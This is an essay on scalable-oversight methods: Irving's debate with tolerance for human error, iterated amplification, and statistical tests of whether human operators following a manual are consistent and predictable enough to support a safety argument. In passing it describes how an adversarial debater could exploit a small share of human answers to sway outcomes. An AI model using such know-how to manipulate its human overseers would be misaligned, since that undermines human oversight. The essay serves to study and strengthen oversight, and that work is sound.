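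In Irving's version of debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution and replace the human's answers to them with anything he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on the human being right about any such set. This holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, but Irving is less sure what happens with realistic limits.

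The condition is demanding because a small fraction of all questions can include every question that matters. If ε is 0.1 per cent and questions about caffeine make up less than that, Bob could rewrite every answer about caffeine, and Alice could never establish that it helps students learn. The discussion under the post includes a similar example about whether a given computer program ever stops. Bob can rewrite every answer that bears on that program, because those answers are a tiny share of the answers about all programs.

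A person's error rate also depends on the distribution of questions. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that trained debaters end up asking them. The debaters might steer towards strange questions that almost never arise naturally, so a person who is wrong on very few normal questions could be wrong on most of these. Designers can record everything the debaters ask, or everything X shows to H in iterated amplification, but they still have to assume that the person responds correctly to most of it.

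To stop Bob from deciding case by case which answers to reject, Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. For each question, Cliff decides whether to reject the human's answer, then returns to his original state. The designers can test Cliff on a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many answers. Cliff is a function with no memory, which an AI system can be but a person can't. The weakness is that Cliff must have worked out a great deal before he knows how the debate will go.

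Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce more accurate answers for comparison, if the designers also know the distribution of questions. He also suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little, but admitted that this isn't a very good option. It sets ε by how much caution the system can tolerate while still making useful progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

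## How to test whether the human is reliably reproduced

Estimating Irving's ε and modelling what Bob will do would both require watching people work. Most methods for this come from research on annotation, which examines how far people's labels and ratings of data can be trusted. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes three properties distinguished by Klaus Krippendorff. Stability means that people repeat their own judgements later, reproducibility means that different people make the same judgements, and accuracy means that judgements stay close to a given standard. For operators, stability is self-consistency and reproducibility is interchangeability. None of the three covers whether designers can predict an operator's output, so that needs a separate test.

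### Five tests

| Test | Claim it could refute | Measure | Origin of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person answers the same query after a delay | H's output depends only on the visible input | Share of repeat answers that match | Annotation research |
| Different people with the same manual answer the same query | Operators are interchangeable | Share of pairs that match, and κ | Annotation research |
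| Designers record predictions for unseen queries | The designers know what H will do | Share of answers inside the predicted set | Constructed here |
| A table or H′ replaces the human | The substitute reproduces H | Agreement on single moves; match between the final answers of whole trees | Single moves: annotation research. Whole trees: constructed here |
| The tests run again after months of work and with a later X | H's behaviour stays the same | Change in each score | Before-and-after comparison: annotation research. Separation of causes: constructed here |

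Except when the test compares whole trees, a query is everything the operator can see, including earlier subquestions and replies, and the operator makes only the next move. If operators made several moves in a row, they would soon be working from different information, as the players in Relay did.

The delay before asking someone the same question again has to be long enough for them to forget their first answer. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Over a quarter of these didn't make the interval between the two rounds clear, and most of the others repeated the items in the same session. Two papers compared several intervals, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

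Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 50 items in each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and label them again two weeks later. People matched their own earlier labels 74.2 per cent of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7 per cent of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed about all these items, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ones, and a test of operators should report ordinary and borderline queries separately. It should also recruit more people than it needs, because 30 people had started the experiment and only 16 stayed. Those who stay may be more careful than those who leave.

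Tests of whether operators are interchangeable should include newcomers. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell to 39 per cent in the round when a new annotator joined. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7 per cent of the texts, while the two returning annotators saw it in 30.0 and 24.7 per cent. People who work together may pick up habits that aren't in the instructions, so the designers should train some operators from the manual alone, without contact with experienced ones.

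Agreement between people can't replace the repeat test either. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their second ratings correlated at 0.678 with each other, but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first ratings. A whole pool of operators could change together in this way, and comparing them only with one another would not detect it.

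To test their predictions, the designers freeze the manual, draw queries they have never seen operators answer, and list the moves they expect for each. They should compare their score with that of people who have read the manual but not the designers' records. If those people predict operators just as well, the designers' experiments have added nothing to their model of Bob. H′ is another useful comparison because it may pick up habits the designers have missed.

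*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for language models that replace annotators. The same test can check a replacement for the human on single moves.

1. Draw a random sample of items, with three human labels for each, and measure agreement with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance as κ does.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the model's and measure agreement again.
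3. Repeat this on many random samples. The model passes if agreement stays within a set margin in at least 95 per cent of them.

By default, disagreement on mixed panels of humans and models may be at most a tenth higher than on all-human panels. If all-human panels score 0.60 for agreement, their disagreement is 0.40, so mixed panels must score above 0.56. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, so replacing a human with a model often fails even for simple labels.

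This is a lenient test of whether a model reproduces people. A model also passes if it raises agreement, as many did, so an H′ that is more uniform than the operators could pass without behaving like them. Omar and colleagues mention another method, the Statistical Turing Test, which is a better test here because it requires the human and mixed panels to be equivalent. A third method, from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the model with each person in turn and accepts it if it does well enough against at least half of them. This method requires the same people to label every item, which designers could arrange for a small group, and it would show them which operators H′ fails to match.

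None of these methods covers whole trees, where a small difference at the root can change everything below it. To test trees, operators could run each root question through two trees staffed by different people and one tree run by the table or H′. Since the two human trees will sometimes disagree, the substitute passes if its answers match those of a human tree about as often as the human trees match each other. If human trees match 80 per cent of the time, a test that can reliably detect a shortfall of ten points needs about 200 root questions, so people would have to complete 8,400 nodes even if each tree had only 21. The designers should also compare the subquestions, since a substitute can reach the same answer through ones they would have rejected.

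*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) shows why the tests need to be repeated later. In the study, 25 people each labelled 30 dialogues for techniques of social influence, such as flattery, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. The total number of technique labels (1,821, then 1,816) and the agreement between people barely changed. But on average people repeated only 65 per cent of their original labels, and their written answers became more detailed more often than less detailed. A team that tracked only totals and agreement would have missed these changes. The labelling itself may not explain all of them, because the researchers also held a question-and-answer session after the first round.

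With a later X, both the operators and the queries may have changed. To tell which change caused a departure from the predictions, the designers can give the new queries to both experienced and newly trained operators. If both groups depart from the predictions, the queries are the likely cause. If only the experienced group does, the work has probably changed those operators.

### Scoring free-form answers

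Operators answer in sentences, so the designers have to decide what counts as the same answer. Suppose Bob answers the same 100 queries about studies twice. The table gives invented results for four definitions of a match. The third column applies each definition to pairs of his answers to different queries, to show how often answers match by chance.

| What counts as a match | Two answers to the same query | Answers to different queries | What a high score would support |
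|---|---|---|---|
| The same words | 3% | 0% | Replacing Bob with a table |
| The same meaning | 60% | 8% | Working out which subquestions a tree will ask |
| The same general plan, such as checking the method first | 85% | 45% | Knowing roughly how the work will go |
| Acceptable to a reviewer as a reply to the query | 99% | 90% | The bottom-up safety argument, if reviewers recognise bad answers |

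Looser definitions make it easier to confirm that Bob is predictable. If any grammatical sentence counted, he would score 100 per cent and the team would learn nothing about him. The last row also has a high rate of accidental matches, because "Was the assignment random?" is an acceptable reply to almost any query about a study.

The bottom-up argument requires only acceptable answers. But a reviewer who sees one move at a time may accept moves that are harmful in combination, like the two innocent-looking questions in Christiano's example about the user's values. The designers should therefore also report the stricter scores.

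People also have to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and they often disagree, as the raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did. The study included pairs of identical responses to check whether raters were paying attention. Designers could add pairs that look alike but differ in an important way, such as "The students were not told" and "The students were now told".

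It helps to score how an operator divides a problem separately from what they ask about each part. Shvets found that an expert reader repeated their divisions much more consistently than their questions, even though the agreement measure, κ, gave no credit for a boundary that moved by one unit. A combined score would have hidden this difference.

When answers fall into categories, κ measures how often operators agree, corrected for matches expected by chance. Suppose operators A and B follow the same manual and each label the same 100 studies "flawed" or "sound". The table shows two possible samples of studies.

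| Sample | Both say "flawed" | Only A does | Only B does | Both say "sound" | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few flawed studies | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Many flawed studies | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

In the first sample, each operator calls 10 per cent of the studies flawed. By chance they would both say "flawed" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time and both say "sound" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, which makes 82 per cent. Then

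κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

The low κ reflects a real weakness, since the operators agreed on only five of the 15 studies that at least one of them called flawed. But κ changes with the mix of queries even when the operators disagree equally often, so a pass mark for κ means little unless the designers also fix the mix. The designers need to measure how often operators depart as well as κ, because the number of departures in a tree depends on that rate and not on κ.

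Neither figure shows that the answers are right. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that annotators can agree because they misread a concept or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. It adds that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful when people write new text instead of assigning labels. People who did not write the manual should therefore help decide which answers are acceptable, since those who wrote it may share its mistakes.

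### How many trials the safety claim needs

Suppose operators make a harmful departure from the manual at a rate p. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If there are no failures, the designers can be 95 per cent confident that p is below the value at which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

A tree of 5,461 nodes contains no harmful departure with probability (1 − p)⁵⁴⁶¹. For 99 per cent of such trees to be free of them, p must be below

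1 − 0.99^(1/5461) ≈ 1.8 in a million.

To show this, the designers need 3 / 0.0000018, or about 1.6 million, trials without a failure. At 15 minutes each, the trials would take about 240 person-years. Ought reported that more than 60 participants were working a combined 150-plus hours a week on its experiments. At 150 hours a week, the trials would last about 52 years.

Even good operators would probably fail this test. If their true failure rate is one in a million, which meets the standard, they still have about an 80 per cent chance of at least one failure in 1.6 million trials. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, they would need a true failure rate of about one in 15 million.

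Testing whole trees takes the same amount of work, since 299 trees without a failure give the same assurance and contain about 1.6 million nodes. But it samples queries in the proportions in which they occur in trees, and it remains valid even if slips within a tree are related, because only the trees have to be independent of one another.

Trials on single nodes are rarely independent, since one person contributes many of them. Suppose some people misread a rule in the manual and always get certain queries wrong. If the designers test 100 operators and find nobody who does this, n is 100, however many queries each answered, and up to 3 per cent of future operators might have the problem. Reviewers may also miss failures. If they catch only half, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The designers can estimate the share that reviewers catch by planting bad answers among the real ones.

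Omar and colleagues report that about 100 items are often enough for their test, but the test measures typical agreement. Even if 100 trials show no departures, p could still be as high as 3 per cent, which would mean about 164 departures in the average tree.

The bound also covers only queries like those in the sample. Suppose one query in ten million is of a kind that always misleads operators. A sample of 1.6 million has about an 85 per cent chance of containing none of these. If a later X words its replies differently and this kind becomes one query in a thousand, the average tree will contain between five and six of them, and the earlier test will not have revealed the problem.

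A larger sample from the old queries wouldn't solve this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, tries to analyse AI models without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It calls this approach "mechanistic", though it has no precise definition of the term. For Bob, the nearest equivalent is an argument from the manual's rules, which holds only as far as he follows them.

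### A complete experiment for the manual scenario

The following experiment, constructed here, would test Saunders's proposal on one task, deciding whether a study supports its conclusion.

Alice's team trains 40 operators on the manual. Another 20 people learn it six months later from the text alone, and 20 more never see it. The team recruits extra people for each group to allow for dropouts. Everyone works on supervised computers, because people who secretly use a chatbot could look more consistent than they are. Shvets found that language models agreed with their own earlier labels at a κ between 0.50 and 0.85, well above the human reader's. However, the models repeated the task almost immediately, while the reader waited at least five weeks.

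After freezing the manual, the team draws 300 queries at random from trees operators have run with the current X. A red team that did not help write the manual adds 100 queries aimed at gaps in it, such as one about the study in which a single coin toss decided which of two classes would get caffeine. Six months later, the team draws another 200 queries from trees run with the new X. Before any operator sees a query, the team lists the moves it expects and gives the list to an outside referee. Reviewers who did not help write the manual later decide whether each answer fits the list, without knowing who wrote the answer.

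The experiment has three rounds.

1. The 40 operators answer 50 queries each, so that five people answer each of the first 400. The people without the manual answer 200 of the random queries, again with five people per query.
2. Six weeks later, each of the 40 operators answers 25 of their queries again, mixed in with ordinary work.
3. After six months of that work, the same 40 operators and the 20 newly trained ones answer the later queries, with five people from each group per query.

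This makes 6,000 answers, or 1,500 hours at 15 minutes each. At 150 hours a week, as in Ought's experiments, people could finish in ten weeks, not counting training and review.

The team also registers the pass marks in advance, because marks chosen after the results are known can mislead. In Ought's film-review experiment, some judges had seen the main claim but none of the evidence. Ought could find a setting afterwards at which every claim accepted from these judges was true, but only two of the 51 claims were accepted at that setting.

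- A query fails if any of the five answers falls outside the team's list. At most eight of the 300 random queries may fail, which would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate for such queries is below 5 per cent. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the team has about an 85 per cent chance of passing.
- At most four of the 200 later queries may fail in each group.
- At most 20 per cent of the answers written for other queries may fit a query's list. Otherwise the team could pass by listing almost everything.
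- Repeat answers must have the same meaning at least 90 per cent of the time, and answers from different people at least 85 per cent of the time.
- No operator with the manual may give a harmful answer to any query.

Apart from the rule on harmful answers, the red team's queries have no pass mark, because they aren't a random sample. If the team uses them to revise the manual, it has to test the new version on fresh queries.

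| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The team meets every pass mark | The team can predict operators on this task, and a larger test is worthwhile |
| Operators agree with themselves and one another, but the predictions fail | Operators share habits that the team doesn't know about |
| Each operator is consistent, but they differ from one another | The manual leaves too much to personal judgement |
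| The predictions hold for random queries but often fail for the red team's | The team understands familiar cases but not the manual's gaps |
| People without the manual fit the predictions equally well | The task makes people predictable, not the manual |
| Both groups depart from the predictions on the later queries | The new X has probably changed the queries in a way that matters |
| Only the experienced group departs from them | Months of work have probably changed the operators |

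Operators with the manual would give 5,000 of the answers. If none is harmful, the rate of harmful answers is below about 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent. At a rate of 0.06 per cent, 99 per cent of trees would be free of harmful answers only if the trees had no more than 16 nodes. Even this estimate is optimistic, because many of the answers come from the same people or respond to the same queries.
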